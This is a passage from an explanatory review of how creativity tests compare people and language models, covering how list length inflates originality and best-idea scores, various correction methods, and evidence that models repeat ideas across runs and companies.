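| Average originality | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best idea | 3.01 | 3.42 |
| Average of the best two ideas | 2.75 | 3.26 |
| Number of rare ideas | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Number of categories | 2.7 | 6.5 |

The model leads on every score except the average, although neither is more creative than the other. Its total is higher simply because it has more ideas to add up. Its best idea is better because the highest of several random draws tends to rise with the number of draws. For a bell curve, the expected highest value is 0.85 standard deviations above the average with three draws and 1.54 with ten:

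best of 3 = 2.5 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 3.01

best of 10 = 2.5 + 1.54 × 0.6 = 3.42

Each of the 13 ideas is equally likely to be the best, and 10 of them are the model's, so the best one is on the model's list 77% of the time. A researcher who compared only the best idea from each list would usually conclude that the model did better.

Each extra idea helps less as the list grows. Going from three ideas to ten raises the expected best score by 0.41 points, while going from ten to 100 raises it by only about 0.6.

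Categories behave in a similar way. The first idea always opens a new category, but later ones increasingly fall into categories the list already has. A list of n ideas is expected to cover 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) categories. Dividing by the number of ideas doesn't correct for this, because it gives the person 0.90 categories per idea and the model only 0.65, which just as wrongly makes the person look more flexible.

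### An old problem in human testing

Adding up rarity scores can make a long list of common ideas look original. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, the supplement to a 2019 scoring review, has a worked example with 143 people. One method gives each idea a weight of one minus the share of people who thought of it. An idea that only one person gave gets 1 − 1/143 = .993, and an idea that 43 people gave gets .70. Ten of these common ideas add up to about 7.0, slightly more than seven unique ones. Runco and colleagues called this kind of total "weighted fluency".

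The overlap is large in real scores too. *Rejoinder* (Silvia, Winterstein and Willse, 2008) reports a median correlation of .88 between fluency and originality in the Torrance norms, so the two scores share about 77% of their variation. Silvia and colleagues argue that researchers can't treat scores this similar as measures of two different abilities. They also suspect that the lower correlations in some small studies are underestimates, because large samples give correlations of around .90.

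Torrance and others replied that creative people simply have more ideas. Silvia and colleagues call this "an admission of psychometric defeat", but a serious argument supports the reply. Forthmann, Szardenings and Dumas (2020), in *On the Conceptual Overlap between the Fluency Contamination Effect in Divergent Thinking*, connect the confound with the equal odds baseline, a model of scientific careers in which the quality of a scientist's output rises linearly with its quantity. In its simplest form, a scientist who publishes twice as many papers will have about twice as many important ones. If the same is true of ideas, a high originality total reflects something real about a person, even though it is a poor measure of how good each idea is.

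That defence is much weaker for a model, because the length of its list depends largely on the prompt. In the brick example, a researcher could triple the model's expected originality total by asking for 30 ideas instead of 10.

Psychologists also learned early that a correction can appear to work better than it does. In 1970, Clark and Mirels reported a correction for drawing tests that reduced the average correlation among the scores other than fluency from .40 to .20. Removing the influence of fluency may not explain the whole drop, because the correction also shortened the test, and a shorter test is less reliable, as *Comment on "Fluency as a Pervasive Element in the Measurement of Creativity"* pointed out in 1971. Low reliability weakens the observed correlation between scores, whatever they measure. If the true correlation between two scores is .50, researchers will observe a correlation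 of .40 when both scores have a reliability of .80, but only .25 when both have a reliability of .50. The comment concludes that the procedure was a partial correction at best.

### Flexibility depends on list length too

Weiss and Wilhelm (2022), in *Is Flexibility More than Fluency and Originality?*, cite two earlier studies in which fluency and flexibility correlated at .86 and .98. They point out that fluency, the number of ideas, equals flexibility, the number of categories, multiplied by the average number of ideas in each category. For example, a list of 12 ideas in four categories averages three per category.

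Part of the high correlation could arise because researchers score the same list twice, often after telling people only to "be creative". To avoid this, Weiss and Wilhelm gave 409 adults separate tasks for fluency, originality and flexibility, each with instructions that matched the scoring. A combined fluency and originality factor still accounted for 61% of the differences in flexibility. The remaining differences had no link with working memory, mental speed or the creative activities people reported.

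Weiss and Wilhelm conclude that flexibility, as they measured it, added nothing useful to the other two scores. They used only one kind of flexibility task, in which people built four-word sentences from given first letters, so a task that asks for uses for objects might give a different result. Their findings are still a reason to be cautious about GPT-4's high flexibility score on the Torrance tests, because its long lists gave it more chances to reach new categories.

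### Does the example fit real data?

Koivisto and Grassini estimated that each extra idea lowered the average human rating by 0.088 points (95% confidence interval 0.044 to 0.133) and raised the rating of the best idea by 0.139 (0.090 to 0.188). Semantic distance showed the same pattern, with the average falling by 0.012 and the best score rising by 0.011.

The brick example predicts no change in the average, so something else must have lowered it. People had only 30 seconds per object, so someone who typed six ideas had about five seconds for each and probably wrote down whatever came to mind, while someone who typed two could be more selective. The instructions also put quality before quantity, and people who followed them would have shorter lists and higher averages.

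This explanation fits the finding that a person's later ideas tend to be more creative than their earlier ones. The coefficient of −0.088 mainly compares lists from different people, so it doesn't show that one person's ideas get worse as the list goes on. It also provides little evidence about chatbots, which supplied only 132 of the lists, while people supplied about 1,000.

The example seems to match the data almost perfectly for the best idea. The typical list had three ideas. In the example, going from two ideas to four raises the expected score of the best idea by 0.28 points, or 0.14 per added idea.

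The match is partly luck, because real ideas varied more than those in the example but the average fell. People's best ideas scored 0.71 points above their average. If the best of three ideas is normally 0.85 standard deviations above the average, the standard deviation must be about 0.71 / 0.85 = 0.84. With that much variation, each extra idea would raise the expected best by about 0.20 if the average stayed the same. Subtracting the 0.088 fall in the average leaves about 0.11, which is still within the confidence interval. Random variation between ideas can therefore explain most of the benefit of a longer list in these data.

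### Averages, best ideas and favourites

The simplest correction is to use the average score per idea. Forthmann, Szardenings and Holling (2018) used averages in *Understanding the confounding effect of fluency in divergent thinking scores* to work out how much of the correlation between fluency and originality is an artefact. In the brick example, averaging removes the model's advantage.

But averaging penalises people for adding decent ideas. Someone with a single idea rated 4 has an average of 4. If they add one rated 3, their average falls to 3.5, even though they still have the first idea.

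Averages of short lists are also less reliable. Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty, in *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away!*, reanalysed AUT answers from two groups of students. The first group of 149 had 30 seconds per object and gave 2.45 ideas on average, while the second group of 226 had three minutes and gave 7.13. The reliability of a student's average score correlated with their number of ideas at .84 in the first group and .92 in the second. So if people give three ideas and a model gives ten, researchers measure the model more precisely than each person. Even for people tested under the same conditions, Hocevar and Michael found in 1979 that averages were unreliable for some combinations of task and scoring method.

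Scoring only the best idea makes sense for someone who needs one good solution, but longer lists keep much of their advantage. The score also depends on a single rating. Forthmann and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Benedek and colleagues in which reliability was .87 for scores based on all the ideas and below .60 for scores based on the best idea alone.

To reduce this noise, Forthmann and colleagues propose ranking each person's ideas from best to worst, fitting a line through the scores, and using the line's height at the first rank as the person's top score. This uses information from the weaker ideas without averaging them in. In the three-minute data, the method gave reliabilities of .92 to .94, compared with .72 for ordinary averages. It doesn't make lists of different lengths comparable, though, because a longer list still has more chances to include a high-scoring idea.

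Silvia and colleagues prefer to have people choose their own two best ideas, which raters then score. Everyone has two ideas scored, but those with longer lists have more to choose from. If both test-takers in the brick example chose perfectly, the model would lead by 0.51 points, even more than on the single best idea, because the person has to include a middling idea in the pair, while a list of ten usually contains two good ones. If they chose no better than chance, the lead would disappear, because each pair would be a random sample of the test-taker's ideas.

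Real people are somewhere in between. Silvia and colleagues report that these scores have only modest correlations with fluency, and occasionally negative ones. The scores also reflect how well people judge their own ideas, which is a different skill. Forthmann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this skill correlated with divergent thinking at only .13. Researchers comparing people with a model must also decide whether the model selects its own best ideas, because if a person selects them, the score partly measures that person's judgement.

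In *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues (2025) used answers from 300 people to compare several of these methods. They also tested snapshot scoring, in which a rater gives the whole list one mark. The newer methods reduced the influence of fluency, but scores needed at least three ideas to be reasonably reliable. Snapshot scores, and best-idea scores that used three ideas, had the strongest links with creative behaviour, openness and people's beliefs about their own creativity. These results come only from people, and a rater might still give a model's list a higher mark because it is long.

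### Adjusting for the count afterwards

Researchers can also leave the lists as they are and use regression to estimate what the scores would have been with equal numbers of ideas. Koivisto and Grassini did this as an extra precaution. It worked reasonably well because they had already matched the counts, so people and chatbots both had lists of two, three or four ideas to compare.

Without such overlap, the regression can't separate the effect of list length from the difference between people and models. If every person gives three ideas and every model gives ten, either could explain a gap in scores.

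A small overlap in the number of ideas is not much better, because the correction then depends on the assumed shape of the line relating the number of ideas to the score. In the study by Domanti and colleagues, students gave about eight ideas per object and ChatGPT-4o gave about 22. Applying Koivisto and Grassini's 0.139 points per idea to that gap of 14 ideas would give a correction of 1.9 points for the best idea, nearly half the width of a five-point scale. In the brick example, where each extra idea adds less than the one before, going from eight ideas to 22 adds only about 0.3 points.

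Regression can fail within a single group too. Fluency and originality correlate at about .90, which Silvia and colleagues think leaves too little independent variation for statistical control to work. Runco disagrees and argues that originality scores stay reliable after researchers control for fluency. Silvia and colleagues accept that such effects exist but say few earlier studies had found more than small ones.

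A regression that covers both people and models usually assumes that an extra idea has the same effect on scores in each group. This assumption is doubtful, because a person with a long list may have worked quickly or tried hard, while a model may have produced a long list only because its prompt specified a larger number.

### Setting the count in advance

Hubert and colleagues, like Koivisto and Grassini, matched the number of ideas in advance, so they did not have to estimate the effect of list length afterwards. If a model and a person each produce three ideas with scores drawn from the same bell curve, their expected total, average and best scores are the same.

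Koivisto and Grassini acknowledge the main objection to matching list lengths, which is that asking a model for only three ideas may limit its performance. In the brick example, cutting the model's list from ten ideas to three would lower the expected score of its best idea by 0.41 points but leave its average score unchanged. So a matched comparison can show whose ideas are better in lists of the same length, but it will underestimate the best idea a user could get by asking the model for more.

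Matching the number of ideas also ignores that people choose how many to write, while the model is told how many. A person who writes three ideas may have thought of six and rejected half, or may have run out after three. When the model is told to write three, the researcher can't tell whether it would have started a longer list with the same ideas.

One way to reduce the first problem is to let the model write a long list and then score many random sets of three ideas from it. The average across these sets shows how well the model would do with three typical ideas, and the full list can still be used to judge its best ideas. The same method works for categories, and ecologists use it, under the name rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. But a person's first three ideas tend to be more obvious than later ones, so a random set from the model's list is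 not quite comparable to them.

Other tasks fix the number of answers for everyone, as the DAT does with its ten words. Each of Weiss and Wilhelm's originality tasks required one answer, such as a nickname for a bathtub or a way to combine two objects into a door stopper. A single answer gives little information, so a reliable score needs many questions, and people may tire before they reach the end. Researchers also can't see how many ideas the test-taker considered. A person might reject four nicknames before writing one down, while a model that reasons before answering might reject 40, so the model would still benefit from having more ideas to choose from.

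### Equal time or equal cost

Giving people and models equal time would bring the problem back, because models write much faster. The results would also depend on the speed of the computers, which has nothing to do with the quality of the ideas.

For a practical choice, it is better to compare people and models at equal cost. Hubert and colleagues paid each participant $8 for a session of about 35 minutes. If $8 bought 1,000 ideas from a model, and their scores followed the bell curve in the brick example, the best idea would have an expected score of about 4.4.

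That figure leaves out the time needed to read all 1,000 ideas, which is nearly three hours at ten seconds each. It also assumes that every idea is an independent draw. If many of the 1,000 are versions of the same few suggestions, the list provides far fewer independent chances of an excellent idea.

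## Are a model's many ideas different from one another?

The ideas in a single list from a model are mostly different from one another. But many of the same ideas come back when someone asks the model again or asks another company's model, while different people's lists have less in common. Studies conflict on whether a single list from a model is less varied than a person's, and on whether models that reason before answering are less repetitive.

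### One list, many runs and many models

A model can list varied ideas and then repeat the whole list in the next run. Within a run, it can avoid repeating itself because its earlier ideas are part of the text it is continuing. A new run starts without that text, so the model may produce the same ideas again. Models from different companies may also tend to produce the same ideas, because their developers train them on similar text. Pool diversity measures how much the ideas of many people, runs or models differ from one another.

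A test that scores each test-taker alone can't measure pool diversity. Suppose five people each list three uses for a brick. All five suggest building a wall, and their other ten ideas are all different. Five runs of a model each give the same three clever uses. Raters who read one list at a time would probably score every run above every person, and the runs could also earn full marks for flexibility if the three uses belong to three categories. But the people produced 11 different ideas in total, while the model produced only three.

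This repetition doesn't harm someone who asks a chatbot once, but a company that asks 50 employees for ideas could get many duplicates if they all consult the same chatbot.

### How often do people and models change category?

Psychologists describe two ways of working through the AUT. A persistent person stays with one kind of use, such as using a brick to break a window, a lock and a nut. A flexible person moves between kinds, such as using the brick as a dollhouse, an exercise weight and a coaster.

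In *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024) compared how often people and models make such moves. They gave 220 Amsterdam students ten minutes to list uses for a brick and ten for a paperclip. They also collected 440 sets of answers from eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which they asked for short phrases and about as many uses as the average student gave.

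Software sorted the uses into 26 categories for the brick and 28 for the paperclip. The researchers counted a "jump" when two consecutive uses fell into different categories and differed enough in meaning. They compared only the first 18 uses in each list, which left about 100 students per object. The most persistent students made 7 to 12 jumps and the most flexible made at least 15.

The number of jumps did not differ significantly between people and models. Individual models had strong tendencies that depended on the object. Llama 3 and Gemini were mostly persistent with the brick and mostly flexible with the paperclip. The correlation between jumps on the two objects was .42 for people and .22 for models.

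Persistent and flexible students had similar originality scores, but among the models, flexible lists scored higher. This may reflect differences between models, since a stronger model could both switch more often and have better ideas.

Jumps are an incomplete measure of variety, because a list that alternated between building and exercise would have many jumps but only two categories. The researchers also removed brick answers that two models had repeated word for word at low temperatures, so those models may look less repetitive than they were.

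A larger study, *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), gave 13 creative tasks to five models and 467 applicants for a Chinese master's degree. On the six tasks that asked for more than one idea or story, the ideas within a model's answer were more similar to each other than those within a person's in most comparisons. When the task was to write two different stories, human judges also found people's pairs more different than the models', except for Claude's pairs on one task.

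The two studies may conflict because they measured different things. Sun and colleagues compared the text of the ideas, so a model that worded every idea the same way would look repetitive even if it changed category each time. The temperature results fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues found that higher temperatures made the ideas within an answer less similar, but Nath and colleagues found that temperature had no effect on the number of jumps in the AUT. Temperature may change a model's wording more than the kinds of use it suggests.

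GPT-4 scored high for flexibility on the Torrance tests, but its lists were so long that the score doesn't settle whether its ideas were different from one another. Hubert and colleagues cite that study as evidence that AI is less flexible than people, although GPT-4's overall score was higher than the students'.

### The same words in run after run

Hubert and colleagues collected 151 DAT lists from people and 151 from GPT-4, a total of about 1,500 words per group. These lists clearly show how much repetition there is between runs.

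| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common word | dog (28 lists) | elephant (98 lists) |
| Next three | car (25), book (25), cloud (22) | symphony (55), microscope (51), quasar (44) |
| Number of different words | 748 | 317 |
| Words that appeared only once | 523 | 152 |

The paper reports that words appearing only once made up 69.92% of the different words in the human group and 47.95% of those in GPT-4's. The counts of different words follow from these percentages.

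"Elephant" was in 65% of GPT-4's lists, so two of those lists picked at random would both contain it about 42% of the time. Two people's lists would both contain "dog" only about 3% of the time. GPT-4 still had the higher average DAT score, because elephant, symphony, microscope and quasar are unrelated to one another and a list's score doesn't depend on the words in other lists.

Repetition between runs makes extra ideas much less valuable. Suppose a model has 30 favourite uses for a brick and picks ten of them at random in each run. No list contains a repeat, but the number of different ideas after k runs is expected to be:

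30 × (1 − (2/3)ᵏ)

Two runs give about 17 different ideas, five give 26 and ten give 29.5. After ten runs, the model has written 100 ideas, and another run would add almost no new ones. Real models don't have a fixed set of equally likely favourites, so they would still produce an occasional new idea.

Haase and colleagues measured exact repetition in their plastic bottle experiment. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model, repeated its own earlier phrases in 64% of its outputs. GPT 5.1 wrote some of the longest lists, and 99.5% of its ideas were unique. The researchers therefore suggest that a high number of ideas is a sign that a model is exploring widely.

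That conclusion is too strong, because the software compared only the wording. It ignored capital letters, extra spaces and final punctuation, but counted ideas as unique if they differed in any other way. It would therefore count "Turn the bottle into a bird feeder" and "Fill it with seed and hang it up for the birds" as two ideas, though they describe the same use. GPT 5.1 wrote roughly 153,000 ideas in 1,000 runs, and a plastic bottle probably has far fewer different uses.

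The effect of one prompt also suggests that varied wording can hide repetition. When Haase and colleagues told models not to use titles or colons, uniqueness fell by 5.9 percentage points, and common ideas such as building a miniature greenhouse appeared word for word more than 100 times. They think the rule narrowed the range of ideas, but the models may have been suggesting the same ideas all along under different titles.

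### How ten answers came to equal eight to ten people

Sun and colleagues report that ten answers from one model are equivalent to the output of 8 to 10 people. They calculated this from human ratings of creativity on 11 of their 13 tasks, leaving out the two that measured variety within an answer.

For each task, they combined ten answers from a model with the answers of a randomly chosen group of people. They took the ten highest-rated answers in this pool, including any ties, and counted how many came from the model. They repeated this 1,000 times for each group size to find the size at which people and the model each supplied half of the top answers. Averaged over the tasks, that size was 10 people for GPT-4 and Claude, 9 for the Chinese models Qwen and SparkDesk, and 8 for GPT-3.5.

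These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because they depend on how many answers the researchers requested. If a model's answers earned the same spread of ratings as people's, ten answers from the model would match ten people. So one answer from a model was about as likely to be among the best as one person's answer, or slightly less likely.

The models' advantage from answering repeatedly grew more slowly after the first ten answers. When the researchers mixed answers from all five models and increased the number from 10 to 50, matching each additional person took 1.85 more answers for divergent thinking, 0.79 for problem solving and about 7 for creative writing. People supplied about two-thirds of the top answers when the researchers pooled up to 50 answers from each model with between 200 and 467 from people.

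The method also doesn't measure how varied a pool of answers is. A model that gave the same excellent answer five times could fill five of the ten top places. This could happen, since the GPT models' adverts for a companion robot were identical in every run at a temperature of 0. Across all 13 tasks, people's answers were less similar to one another than the models'. Ten answers from a model may therefore match ten people's answers in quality but contain fewer different ideas.

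Models also gave more ideas than people in the same number of answers. On the two tasks that asked for lists, people averaged 3.68 valid ideas per answer and the models averaged 8.85, so ten model answers contained nearly 90 ideas, compared with about 37 from ten people. All five models date from the first half of 2023, so the exact break-even points are out of date.

### Do different companies' models give different ideas?

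Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether a user who is tired of one chatbot's suggestions would get different ones from another. They gave 102 people and 22 models the AUT with five objects, the DAT, and Forward Flow, a task in which each word should follow from the one before. Models from the same company may be alike because they share a design or training data, so the main comparison used one model from each of seven companies.

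The researchers distinguish individual originality from the variability of a group. They measured originality as the semantic distance between the object and one test-taker's ideas, and variability as the semantic distance between two test-takers' whole lists. They compared every pair within a group, which gives 21 pairs of models and 5,151 pairs of people for each object.

The models matched or beat people on individual originality, but their lists were much more similar to one another than people's were. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, though still less varied than people's. Some online participants may have secretly used a chatbot, which would have made the human lists more alike, so the true gap could be larger.

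The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reports the same finding. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* points out that users who switch chatbots for a different creative direction may be disappointed.

Models may also be becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the AUT to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and compared models from different companies within each group. The average distance between their lists fell from about .50 in the earliest group to below .40 in the latest. For responses to 100 everyday open-ended requests, it fell only from about .34 to just above .32. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 reanalyses, each with a different selection of models.

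The researchers conclude that models are becoming less creative, but they measured only how similar the ideas were, not their originality or quality, and no people took part. They describe the AUT as a request for uses that are as original and unexpected as possible, but according to *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, which reused their data, the prompt for a brick asked only for "as many uses as you can think of", up to ten. Newer models may have converged on the obvious uses, which are a reasonable reply to that prompt. They may also follow its formatting rules more closely, which would make their lists look more alike.

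### The human ideas that models rarely have

People's ideas could be more varied only because people have more bad ones. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* tests this by looking for human ideas that models rarely produce and checking how good those ideas are.

The researchers compared GPT-5-mini's count-matched lists of uses for a brick or a knife with 481 lists by 241 people, who had three minutes per object.

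To measure how far a list expands the range of ideas, the researchers created a score called EDGE. Software first finds clusters of similar uses, such as those about building. It then measures two things for each use:

- **Isolation:** how far the use is from any dense cluster. Breaking up a brick to make dye is an isolated idea.
- **Ambiguity:** how poorly the use fits any single cluster. The software gives each use a membership score between 0 and 1 for every cluster, and ambiguity is one minus the highest score. If the highest is .9, ambiguity is .1, and if it is .4, ambiguity is .6. A game of "extreme Jenga" with bricks falls between clusters in this way.

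The researchers did this with three sets of vectors, averaged the results over each list and put them on a common scale. They also applied the method to college admissions essays and to advice for a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. The table shows how much higher people scored.

| Task | People compared with | Human lead in EDGE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
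| Uses for a brick or knife | GPT-5-mini | 1.30 | 1.13 to 1.43 |
| Uses for a brick | 66 models, one list each | 1.51 | 1.42 to 1.61 |
| Uses for a fork | People working with GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Advice about the roommate | GPT-5-mini | 1.14 | 0.99 to 1.28 |
| Admissions essays | GPT-5-mini | 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.05 |

These leads are very large. The researchers standardized the scores across two groups of equal size, so the lead could not exceed 2, even if all the human lists had the same score and all the machine lists had the same lower score.

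The researchers then measured how far each human list was from GPT-5-mini's lists and compared this distance with the list's originality. For the brick and the knife, the relationship was close to zero, whether people rated the ideas (.03) or the CLAUS software did (.01). Human ideas that GPT-5-mini rarely produced were therefore about as original as those it often produced. When the researchers measured distance from the 66 models' lists instead, the more distant brick lists were somewhat more original, with coefficients of .17 for human ratings and .16 for CLAUS. These effects are small, but we would expect the opposite pattern if the unusual human ideas were mostly bad.

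The other tasks gave similar results. People rated advice that was far from GPT-5-mini's as more original (.20) and about equal in quality (.02). Software trained on experts' ratings gave distant essays higher scores for creativity (.33). The people who wrote distant essays also had slightly higher SAT scores (.10) and college grades (.05).

Human raters scored only the human answers, so the study doesn't show that people's ideas were better than the models'. For the AUT, the raters scored only originality, so some of the unusual uses might not work.

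A high automatic score for a model's list is not evidence that the list adds anything new to the pool. Among people, lists that expanded the range of ideas tended to get higher originality scores from CLAUS (.45). Among GPT-5-mini's lists, the relationship was slightly negative (−.11), and across the 66 models it was about zero.

Differences in wording could account for some of the human lead. GPT-5-mini used about 11 words for each use of a brick, and people used about four. If its long answers shared a style, the software might have placed them closer together. In the comparison with 66 models, the models' answers were shorter than people's, averaging fewer than two words, and people still had a large lead. But only the people in that comparison had been told to give unusual uses. Each comparison avoids the other's main problem, so the human lead is probably real, although its exact size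 is uncertain.

Patel, Wenger and Roger Beaty worked on this study and on others described in this section. The 66 lists come from data that Patel and colleagues collected. These results therefore support one another less strongly than results from separate teams and data would.

### Do reasoning models cover more ground?

The clearest evidence that models can match people's variety comes from science. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 models proposed hypotheses for research puzzles taken from recent papers. Each model gave as many hypotheses as the researchers had in the original paper. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

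The 19 other models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The reasoning models covered a wider range, and the diversity of their hypotheses did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. Several ways of measuring similarity gave the same result. Model size alone did not explain the difference.

The study's finding about diversity comes from software that compared the texts, not from its best-known part, a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses based on their own papers. Each puzzle had human hypotheses from only one team, so the study can't show how much the hypotheses would have varied if many teams had worked on the same puzzle independently.

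Models can also cover a wide range of ideas and still miss a particular kind. In 0.8% of papers, researchers proposed that an expected effect does not exist, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where researchers had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this from published research, which favours positive results.

The October study seems to conflict with the finding about reasoning models, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its ideas covered a much narrower range than people's. The task may explain the difference, since a scientific puzzle comes with detailed background that a reasoning model can develop in several directions, while the AUT gives only the name of an object. The groups also differed. One study used seven reasoning models together, and the other mostly used repeated runs of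 a single model. Nobody has yet given the same AUT question to many reasoning models, many other models and many people, with equal numbers of ideas.

### Working with a chatbot or with another person

People often use a chatbot to help with their own ideas, so the diversity of the pooled ideas also depends on what people add. Lai, Beaty and colleagues compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. Partners took turns on the AUT and a storytelling task. Two of the researchers described the results to McAuliffe in *Q&A* (2026).

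The people working with AI produced about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 from the human pairs. But when the researchers pooled everyone's ideas, those from the human pairs were more diverse, and their advantage grew as the session went on. The AI's ideas were also much longer, at about 13 words compared with three. The human-AI pairs seemed more original until the researchers accounted for length.

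A chatbot's repetition explains only part of the difference. When the researchers left out the partner's ideas, people who had worked with another person still gave more varied ideas than those who had worked with AI. Lai suggests people working with AI may have been less engaged. Beaty suggests people draw on their own experiences, while a chatbot tends towards predictable answers. The interview doesn't describe a test of either explanation.

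The human pairs also had an advantage in numbers, since they drew on the experiences of 136 people, while the other group had 72 people and an AI partner. The comparison is useful for deciding whom to work with, but it doesn't show whether AI makes a person's ideas less varied than they would be alone. The fork comparison in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* addresses that question more directly. In it, people working alone expanded the range of ideas more than people working with GPT-4, although the researchers recruited the two groups separately.
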